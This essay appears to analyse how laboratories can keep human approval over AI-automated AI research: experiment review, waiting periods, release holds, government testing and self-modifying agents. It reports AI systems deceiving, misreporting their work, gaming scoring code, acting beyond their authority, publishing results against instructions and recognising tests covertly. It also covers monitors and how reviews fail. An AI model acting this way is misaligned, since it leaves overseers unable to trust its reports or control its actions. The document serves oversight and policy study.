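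The best filter raises a coding score by 1.5 points, and the agents propose using it for model B. The proposal goes to a reviewer, who asks how many filters the agents tried, because the best of 300 will look good even if none of them works. Suppose the scores of identical training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 300 useless filters would then look about 1.4 points better than the original data, so the reported gain could be almost entirely luck.

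She has the team train both versions again and test them on questions the agents have never used. The gain shrinks to 0.3 points. She also reads 50 of the pages that the filter removed and finds that many explain how to report security flaws responsibly, something the coding test doesn't measure. She rejects the change. Someone approving each of the 300 runs separately would have had little reason to refuse any of them.

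Reviewing each change separately would still miss the gradual loss of written reasoning described earlier, so every month the laboratory compares model B's current design with model A on a fixed set of measures, including the length of readable reasoning. If the head of safety has to approve any total loss above 10%, the sixth 2% cut triggers a review. Someone has to be responsible for this total, since the person who approves the sixth change may not know about the other five.

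### Signs that the approvals are failing

Agents may split large jobs to stay under the size limit, sometimes only because small jobs get chips sooner. In the invented laboratory, if the number of weekly jobs just below 1,000 chip-hours rose from 10 to 80, that would be a reason to investigate. Checkpoints can also reveal splitting, because a job that starts from another job's saved weights is usually a continuation of it. The scheduler should apply the limit to the combined size of linked jobs.

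Approval times are also easy to check. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word request takes four minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in nine seconds hasn't read it. If each review should take half an hour, one person can handle 16 requests in an eight-hour day, so 120 approvals from one person in a day means that most of the reviews were too short. Months without a refusal are another warning sign, though they could also mean that the requests are good. To find out which, the laboratory can occasionally insert a request with a serious flaw and see whether the reviewer refuses it.

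Lermen expects checking to decline even among conscientious staff, because people who watch a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few good results. Researchers have documented this pattern in other kinds of automation, and Bodkin and colleagues' study of open-source AI projects is consistent with it. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, the share fell below 30%. AI can't explain the whole gap, because people reviewed only about 50% of these accounts' changes in early 2024, before agents were common. Among projects that were active throughout, the recent fall was smaller, to about 40%.

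Reviewers may see only summaries, especially when short of time. An OpenAI researcher known as roon, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output. A summary can be accurate and still leave out the 299 filters that failed. Warning signs include reviewers who never open the original logs and reports that contain no failed experiments. For each summary, the laboratory could have the reviewer choose one run at random, read its log, and note anything important that the summary left out.

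Depending on AI may also make people worse at this work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their ability to understand concepts, read code and find bugs, without a significant average gain in speed. If that also happens to experienced researchers, a laboratory can't assume that today's reviewers will be able to take over from an automated reviewer next year. Regularly checking some logs without AI help would keep reviewers in practice.

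Agents may also game the measures used to score them. Warning signs include edits to the scoring code and gains that disappear on questions the agents haven't seen. People who run a hidden test should limit how often agents can submit results to it, because repeated attempts gradually reveal what scores well.

Individual projects may also look healthy while the whole research programme drifts towards whatever is easiest to measure. Lermen argues that automation favours capabilities work, which has clear scores, over alignment work, where goals such as honesty are hard to define. In the invented laboratory, agents might gradually fill every project's spare budget with coding experiments. A monthly count of runs by subject would show this, and a research lead could decide whether the laboratory wanted it.

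An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview that Lermen cites, Anthropic's probes of the model's internal activity found signs in 29% of transcripts that it recognised a test, but the model wrote that it was being tested in only about 1%. A reviewer who reads only the written reasoning would miss most of these cases, so the laboratory should also compare how agents behave in labelled tests and in ordinary work.

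## Deciding when a new model may work on its successor

No check on small experiments covers the choice of which model the agents run on. Changing that model is a separate decision, and it can speed up all the experiments at once. Staff can easily make this change without much thought, because they only have to connect the agents to a new set of weights.

### How internal use closes the loop

A finished model affects research only once staff and agents start using it, and then every project gets a better assistant on the same day. If model B makes a laboratory's research 25% faster than model A did, work that would have taken ten weeks takes eight, even if model B is never released to customers.

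According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported in March came while the model was still internal. Holding back the release may have reduced misuse, but it didn't stop the model from speeding up Anthropic's own research.

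The post treats internal use as a better point to intervene than release. A model that does most of the research on its successor can influence that successor's goals. If a badly aligned model passes its goals on to a more capable successor, people who wait until release to check will be testing a system that may be able to appear safe, and competition will push them to approve it. This argument assumes a model that works with far less supervision than today's models. But AI research starts to speed up with internal use, even if the model's goals are harmless.

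METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that merely storing a powerful model's weights could be a security threat because someone might steal them. Restricting use does not prevent theft, so a developer needs strong security from the moment the weights exist.

### The proposed waiting periods

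*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, safety and security work is exempt. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

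As part of a wider plan for legislation, Amodei also wants a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, that a qualified agency could extend substantially. He wants to distinguish routine help from AI, such as writing code to filter data, from a future model that builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has suggested a much longer gap, in which developers could use only models trained at least nine months earlier. Anna Wang proposes a more definite starting point for the gap, which would begin when the developer files a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can recalculate the code, but nobody can work out the weights from it.

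Anthropic's small training test gives some idea of how much nine months can matter. The speed-up in that test rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview eleven months later. Under a nine-month rule, researchers in April 2026 would have had to use models from July 2025 or earlier, such as Opus 4. By contrast, a 14-day wait starting on February 24 would have ended on March 10.

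### How many generations fit in a year

Suppose the first new generation takes 60 days to build, and each later one takes half as long because the models doing the research keep improving. The total time for *n* generations is:

60 + 30 + 15 + … = 120 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) days

In this model, six generations take about 118 days, and an unlimited number fits within 120 days.

Now add a wait of *w* days after each generation, and assume that all work on the next one stops until the wait ends. The time for *n* generations becomes:

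120 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n × w days

With a 14-day wait, 17 generations can finish their waits within a year, the last on about day 358. A 60-day wait allows four, the last on day 352.5. A 90-day wait allows two, the last on day 270, and the third would be ready on day 375. A nine-month wait allows only one.

In this model, a 14-day wait cuts the number of generations from unlimited to 17. That exaggerates the effect of a short wait, partly because the model lets build times shrink towards zero. In practice, a training run needs a great deal of arithmetic, and the available chips limit how fast a developer can do it. The last column of the table therefore assumes that no generation takes less than 30 days to build.

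| Wait after each generation | Generations in a year if build times keep halving | Generations in a year if no build takes under 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 11 |
| 14 days | 17 | 7 |
| 60 days | 4 | 3 |
| 90 days | 2 | 2 |

With that limit, a 14-day wait removes about a third of the generations. The 60-day and 90-day waits still make a large difference.

The mathematical model also assumes that research stops during the wait, but Anthropic's rule restricts only the new AI model, so older models can keep building the next generation. If each generation does research twice as fast as the one before, the previous model needs 60 days for a build that the new one could finish in 30. The next table shows what happens with a 60-day wait and no minimum build time.

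| Generation | Built by | Finished | Allowed in research | Allowed in research if all work stopped during waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing model | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 2 | Existing model | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 210 |
| 3 | Generation 1 | Day 150 | Day 210 | Day 285 |
| 4 | Generation 1 | Day 180 | Day 240 | Day 353 |

Without any waits, the fourth generation would be ready for research on day 113. Four 60-day waits delay it by about 127 days if work continues during them, compared with 240 days if work stops, a difference of about 16 weeks.

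Waiting *w* days before a new model may work on its successor delays a single long build by roughly *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. A 60-day wait causes a 12-day delay if *s* is 1.25 and a 30-day delay if *s* is 2. A wait therefore slows research most when the new model is a big improvement, which is when people most need time to study it and when the developer has most to gain by skipping the wait. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits the pace of research, *s* will be close to 1 and the wait will cause little delay.

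In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's more detailed model. The estimates are based on the assumption, which Lifland calls generous, that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

| Wait | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
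|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They suggest that a wait at each generation delays full automation of AI research by about the length of one wait, rather than by that length times the number of generations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations before people lose control and no progress during the waits, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. His figure is probably too high for six generations, because older models would keep working during the waits. He considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

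Lifland also wants a longer wait, but expects the 14-day rule to have a larger effect than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. In the model, the pretraining delay has an effect of only two to three days because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

### What the rule has to settle

Anthropic's waiting period starts after training, but training has no obvious end date. A developer might finish pretraining in May, run reinforcement learning until July and make small corrections until September. If the waiting period starts only when training officially ends, staff could use a strong checkpoint from June in their research before the wait began. The rule should also bar research use of unfinished checkpoints.

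When a developer files a model's fingerprint, a code computed from its weights, the auditor has a definite date from which to count the waiting period. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so the auditor can later check whether the agents are running the model the developer filed. But if a safety correction restarts the 60-day wait on day 50, the developer has a reason to skip the correction. The auditor could let a corrected model keep its original date if it does no better than before on a fixed set of research tasks. The fingerprint can't show whether anyone used the model during the wait, so the auditor also needs logs that record the fingerprint of the model that produced each answer.

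A waiting rule also has to define which models must wait. Anthropic's rule covers a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Amodei's proposed law would cover one with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could avoid both by releasing small updates to its staff. Ten updates that each improve research performance by 2% improve it by about 22% in total (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), though none looks significant alone. Comparing each update with the last model that completed a wait would catch the cumulative gain. The rule should also define whose frontier counts. If it is the industry's, a company in second place could immediately put a much better model to work, as long as that model was still behind the leader's.

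The exemption for safety work has a good purpose, which is to let the strongest available model help find flaws, including its own. But Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. If the new model writes a program that halves the computing needed for safety tests, the same program would also reduce the computing needed for capability experiments. A developer could list the exempt projects before training ends and keep their code out of the successor's training until the wait is over. An outside evaluator could then read a sample of what those projects produced.

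Work that is exempt from the waiting period can also be dangerous. The July attack on Hugging Face began with a test, and a waiting period is meant to allow testing. Strong containment therefore has to be in place from the first day of the wait.

The rule also has to cover whether training may continue during the wait. If it may, the developer could end the wait with a better checkpoint than the one people tested. Treating that checkpoint as a new model with its own wait would solve this, but the developer could then always be doing research with a model a few weeks behind its best one. This might be acceptable, since people would have studied every model before it was used in the research.

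Stopping all training would slow progress more, but leaving 50,000 chips idle for 14 days would cost about $34 million at the rate of $2.4 million a day from the earlier example of a training run. In practice the company would use the chips for other work, as OpenAI's staff did after the Astra restriction in August. Someone should decide in advance whether older models may use the time to prepare thousands of experiments for the new model to run on the day its wait ends.

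### OpenAI withdraws a model from its staff

OpenAI has already paused internal access to a model because of how it behaved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI gave to staff for limited, monitored use. Earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior.

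The model also published a research result, a better way to train a small language model, although its instructions allowed it to report results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already built on it, and a competitor's model later did too. So even limited use of a model inside one company can speed up research elsewhere.

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions. It also made the sessions easier for users to inspect. A new monitor checks the session as a whole, since a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

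Letting the user judge whether an alert is false is convenient, but the user wants the work finished and may dismiss alerts too quickly. Someone outside the project should decide on serious alerts.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity. This evidence is limited because replays don't always reproduce the original behaviour and OpenAI graded the results itself. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say who approved restoring access or what result would have led that person to refuse.

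OpenAI concludes that testing before deployment must be combined with limited use and the ability to pause. That is a fair objection to any waiting period that keeps a model switched off, because nobody would find the faults that appear only in real work. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that internal use can help a company judge a model's alignment, but would rather the company start with work that has lower stakes than AI research. A waiting period can allow this by barring only some uses.

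The wait should also last longer than the longest task the developer plans to give the model. OpenAI says such a model's actions may unfold over weeks. Even if a developer runs a hundred copies in parallel during a 14-day wait, none of them will show a fault that appears only in the third week of a task.

A waiting period that simply expires causes a delay but doesn't require anyone to make a decision. The table shows how a developer might turn a 60-day wait into a series of decisions.

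| Period | Who may use model B, and for what | Who decides on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–14 | Safety and security staff, for tests in sandboxes | Head of safety |
| Days 15–45 | A small group of staff, for monitored work unrelated to AI research | Head of safety, after reading the logs of the worst sessions |
| Days 46–60 | The same group, while an outside evaluator reviews the evidence | Chief executive, with the evaluator's written opinion |
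| After day 60, if approved | Research agents, for small experiments only | Research lead and head of safety together, before model B may change the next model's main training code |

If the chief executive hasn't answered by day 60, model B should not be used for research. In a similar case, The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

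### Objections to waiting

Häggström objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a developer on a path to disaster should take every chance to delay the disaster, whatever its rivals do. Amodei argues that good practices at one company push others to copy them, partly because they attract staff. He also argues that stopping development would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

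A developer can agree with Amodei and still wait longer than 14 days. Lifland estimates that a 60-day wait would set a company back about two months, which a company six months ahead of its rivals could accept but a company one month ahead might not. Lifland calls the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" because of the delay it would cause, and says it also seems good as practice. A short wait requires a company to build the same logs, permissions and reviews as a long one.

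Another objection is that the length of the wait has nothing to do with safety, since a harmless model would wait as long as a dangerous one, and the dangerous one might be no safer on day 61. Business Standard notes that there is no common method for judging whether a model can safely help train its successor. That is the best argument for a fixed wait, because people can count days without agreeing on what counts as safe. The lack of a method also suggests treating the number of days as a minimum.

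Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company is observing its waiting period. Tech Trenches compares the rule to a written instruction for a coding agent, and describes an agent that twice ignored an instruction in capital letters. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who work inside a company. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator needs fairly little access to check a waiting period. The scheduler and the system that serves the models could reject research requests for the new model's fingerprint until a set date, and the evaluator could submit a request every few days to confirm that it is rejected. This wouldn't catch a researcher who labels capability work as safety work, so the evaluator would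 still have to read some of the exempt projects.

A company could also release a model to the public during its wait. Outside developers might then use it in their own AI research while its maker could not. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively favours releasing first for models nearly able to automate AI research, because this lets the public see what a model can do before the company uses it to build a stronger one. But the wait would do little to slow the field if rivals used the model straight away. The post says that Anthropic has begun trying to block customers from using its models for frontier AI research. Such blocks would have to work for the whole wait, against customers with good reason to disguise their work.

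## Deciding whether to release a model

Most safety rules and news coverage concern public release, the last decision in the sequence. By the time executives decide whether to release model B, it may have been working on its successor for months. The release decision determines which outsiders may use model B and on what terms.

### From test results to a launch

Staff test what the model can do, especially in hacking, biology and AI research, and whether it follows its instructions. They compare the results with the danger levels in the company's safety policy, then add safeguards such as classifiers that detect requests for help with an attack. Outside evaluators may run their own tests. The developer summarises the evidence in a system card. A safety committee advises the executives, who decide whether to release the model.

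American developers do most of this voluntarily. The main exception is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it.

| Part of the decision | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Capability tests | The developer chooses them, but California requires it to publish how it assesses catastrophic risk |
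| System card | Voluntary, though California's required report covers some of the same ground |
| Outside testing | Voluntary, but the California report must say how far outsiders took part |
| Government testing | Voluntary |
| Committee or board sign-off | The developer's own rules |
| Staged access | Voluntary |

European Union law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It also lets the European Commission tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

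A legal duty to follow a framework is only as strict as the framework. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that the company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. thezvi also doubts that mandatory testing would change much by itself, because the large developers already test before release and use outside testers. Testing matters only if a bad result has consequences, so a safety committee could write down, before seeing any results, which ones would stop the launch.

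Executives can also release a model in stages. Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February 2026 but at first gave it only to a few partners, who used it to test and strengthen their defences against hacking, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic released a model of that class to the public in June.

Each stage is harder to reverse than the one before. A developer can switch a model off for its own staff in minutes and close partners' accounts almost as quickly. After a public release, people keep the answers they copied, and a developer can't take back published weights. Access can leak even when only a small group has it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a web article openly sceptical of Anthropic, reports that a group on Discord got into Mythos Preview on its first day.

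### What a release hold leaves alone

Withholding a model stops most outsiders from using it to attack software or plan other harm. It also stops rivals from training models on its answers. But the developer's agents can still use it to build the next model.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic estimated that AI doing AI research accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in the company's pace, according to Freedom Bunker. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, taking AI out of research would bring it back to roughly 1.2, while keeping new models from customers would have no direct effect on it. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard to check.

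A release hold could even speed up research for a while. Suppose a company uses 40,000 chips for research and has reserved another 10,000 to serve model B to customers. If it postpones the launch and lends those 10,000 chips to its researchers, they have 25% more computing power. The lost sales would eventually shrink the budget for new chips, but that could take much longer. An auditor who hears about a release hold should ask how the company is using the chips it had reserved for the launch.

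### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model deceived more than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

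One of the model's improvements also made these faults harder to avoid. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard. An agent that keeps trying to get around a software bug may also try to get around a restriction. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making it more restrained. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

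Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. That could mean a lower standard for models used by staff, although the same faults can do serious damage in research. Suppose an agent runs 50 experiments, ten of them crash, and it reports that all 50 succeeded. A customer might lose an afternoon's work to a mistake like this, but a laboratory might build the error into its next model, and the person who approves changes to that model would be relying on a false report. When a fault blocks release, the laboratory should therefore decide separately whether research agents may use the model.

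Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra changed what customers could buy, but neither Rai nor Mint mentions a limit on staff use of the model. The general pause that followed another model's escape on September 20 was still in force, and it directly slowed the improvement loop by stopping staff from using OpenAI's most capable models with tools.

Reusing the base model, as OpenAI reportedly hoped to do, would preserve the most expensive part of the work. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and, according to the newsletter post *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The shelving made customers wait perhaps a few weeks longer for a new Astra, and there is little sign that it slowed OpenAI's research.

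### Anthropic holds back its newest models

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was holding back newer models until its misuse classifiers improved. Three weeks earlier, the company had released Fable 5.2 and, only to vetted organisations, Mythos 5.2. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, told CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays to internal and commercial launches costly. Only the internal delay could slow Anthropic's research directly. The Straits Times does not name the model or give the length of the delay. By the same calculation as for a waiting period, a 30-day delay to a model that makes research 25% faster would set its successor back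 by about six days. The effect would be smaller if some researchers already had access, as the word "full" suggests.

| | OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's November hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The model misreported its actions and exceeded its authority | Classifiers weren't good enough at detecting misuse |
| Public access | OpenAI cancelled the release and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Anthropic paused new frontier releases but had just launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
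| Staff access | No reported limit apart from the general September pause | Anthropic delayed full use of one model |
| Direct effect on the improvement loop | Probably little | Some delay, of unknown length |

Anthropic's earlier hold on Mythos affected only outsiders. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei cited the four-month hold in defending the company's record. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The hold did give rivals four more months to catch up commercially.

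### Government tests before release

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they already had. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers supply versions with reduced safeguards. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

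President Trump added a voluntary early-access arrangement in an executive order on June 2. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft set 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

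CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finalised the testing framework in August. The administration had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to answer them. But outsiders need to know what happens after a bad result, and officials could publish that without revealing the questions.

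Suppose officials find on day 20 that model B can break into a power company's control system. They can warn the developer and help it choose its trusted partners, so that the power company gets early access. A new Treasury clearinghouse can help affected companies patch the flaw. But officials can't stop the launch, because the order gives the government no authority to approve or block one (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

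Officials still have informal power. Mondaq suggests that taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and a damaged reputation. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that a government role in choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, and Collin Burns lost his job as its director after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. Its staff may therefore find it hard to give either the administration or a company an unwelcome result.

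Britain's AI Security Institute also has no formal power to block a model, but it can publish its findings. Mint reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks reach a target through software it trusts.

The American review also starts too late to control the improvement loop. It begins 30 days before trusted partners get access, but the developer's own staff may have had the model for much longer. If Anthropic's partners first got Mythos in early April, a 30-day review would have started in early March, after more than a week of internal use.

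Amodei has proposed stronger government powers. In June he wrote that releases "should be blocked or reversed" if models fail high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. In November he proposed that developers be required to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If a model posed an unacceptable risk, authorities could stop its training, internal use and release under a clearly defined procedure.

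Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that this makes the regulator a single point of failure, since Amodei doesn't say who would control the officials. Deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, though they would slow an urgent stop. Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants strong powers. 凤凰网 reports that in October Nathan Calvin and other policy researchers accused the company of backing a draft federal bill that would override stricter state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to halt dangerous AI. Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

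### The cost of secrecy and the cost of release

Holding models back widens the gap between what a laboratory has and what the public knows. Freedom Bunker reports that people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic say both have unreleased models far more capable than any they have shipped. This is weak evidence because the people are unnamed. Faster progress would widen the gap even if companies delayed releases no longer than they do now. If models improved twice as fast, a four-month delay would keep as much progress from the public as an eight-month delay used to. Customers, legislators and independent researchers would be planning around a much weaker model than the one in use at the laboratory.

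One drawback of releasing a model is that it speeds up everyone else. Customers can use the model in their own AI research, and rivals learn what is possible and try to match it. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The size of this effect depends on how far ahead the model is. If three competitors already sell something similar, one more release changes little. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so Anthropic's hold probably did little to slow the field.

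The decision is harder for a model far ahead of its rivals, because releasing it would help others most and hiding it would leave the public most misinformed. But a developer can publish what a model can do without letting everyone use it. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said its hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. Officials could then respond to that information. Trump signed his order a week before the public got a Mythos-class model on June 9, and Mondaq names Mythos among the models that prompted the order.

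Publishing results without access has drawbacks too. Readers have to trust the developer's account, and rivals can use even a list of test scores as a target. Outside evaluators can check the account without a public release. Developers could therefore publish a system card within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, after a new model starts internal research work, whether or not they plan to release it. In the card, they should disclose which faults or dangers are delaying release and whether the company's research agents are using the model in the meantime.

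## Keeping approval over a system that changes itself

Release decisions, waiting periods and safety cases all depend on someone having a new model to decide about, and there may be no new model when a running system changes itself. The bank's software-repair agent from the first section rewrote its own search tool overnight. Nobody scheduled a training run, so no safety case reached anyone with a veto. The agent kept working as it changed, so there was no finished model to test. Staff also never had to move their agents from model A to model B, a handover that someone could have refused.

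If the agent makes 40 such changes a month, the version running in June may share little except its name and weights with the one staff tested in January, though the January approval would still be on file.

### What a system can change about itself

People can inspect some kinds of change much more easily than others.

| What changes | Example for the bank's agent | How long it lasts | What a person can inspect |
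|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | It saves advice on when to use the search tool | Until someone deletes the note | Plain text |
| Tools and surrounding code | It rewrites the search tool | Until someone replaces the code | Code, with a record of each edit |
| Its own evaluator | It rewrites the tests that judge its repairs | Until someone restores the old tests | The new tests, though old and new scores no longer compare |
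| Weights during use | It trains on the day's repairs while it works | Often one session | Only behaviour, through tests |

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "harness" for everything around a model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, tools and memory. According to the survey, changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely, while weight changes made during use typically last for a session. A short note saved to memory can therefore do more lasting damage than a weight update made during use. If the agent saves the line "skip the slow tests, they always pass", every later repair goes without those tests.

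Changing the evaluator, the mechanism that scores the system's work, has a wider effect than changing a tool because it alters which later changes the system will keep.

### A machine that needs a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. One part of the program acts in the world and another searches for proofs. People supply a utility function, which is a formula for how well things are going, and a set of axioms describing the hardware, the program's starting code and what they know about its surroundings.

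The searcher works through pairs, each made of a replacement program and a proof about it. It runs a replacement only when the proof establishes this:

utility of switching now > utility of keeping the current code and continuing to search

The right-hand side already counts any better replacement the search might find later, so the machine never takes a small gain now if the expected result of waiting is better. It may also rewrite the proof searcher, and it may change its goal if the new goal is provably better by the standard of the old one.

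With such a machine, people would make their decisions once, when they wrote the utility function and the axioms. The proofs would guard against changes that fail to serve the stated goal, but they couldn't correct a badly stated goal. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task that rewards repeating one simple action as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because doing so would serve that goal.

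Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove is beneficial. Some limits come from logic, since Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Practical limits appear much sooner. Proving that a new search tool will help the bank's agent would require axioms describing how a language model with billions of weights will respond to the tool's output on faults that nobody has reported yet, and nobody knows how to write those axioms. Even a plausible improvement can backfire, because a testing tool that suits one agent may confuse another.

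### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting program and dropped the proof. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own code and then takes a test. The weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stay fixed. It works like this:

1. **Archive.** The archive begins with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.
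2. **Choice of parent.** The program picks an agent from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
3. **Proposed edit.** A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. **Benchmark test.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the strongest candidates go on to a total of 200.
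5. **Selection.** The program discards versions that can no longer edit code. All the others join the archive, even those that score worse than their parents.

In step 2, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + working offspring)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% of the tasks and has no offspring gets about 0.05, so the search occasionally returns to weak versions.

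After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could view part of a file or replace an exact piece of text, while the first one had to overwrite whole files. They also made several attempts and picked the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

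Much of that gain didn't depend on the system improving its own ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the original agent made every edit, and it reached 39.0% for about $10,000. Repeated search produced 19 of the 30 points, and letting better agents do the editing accounted for the other 11. When they repeated the cheaper Polyglot run three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 11-point gap is unlikely to be luck if SWE-bench scores vary about as much.

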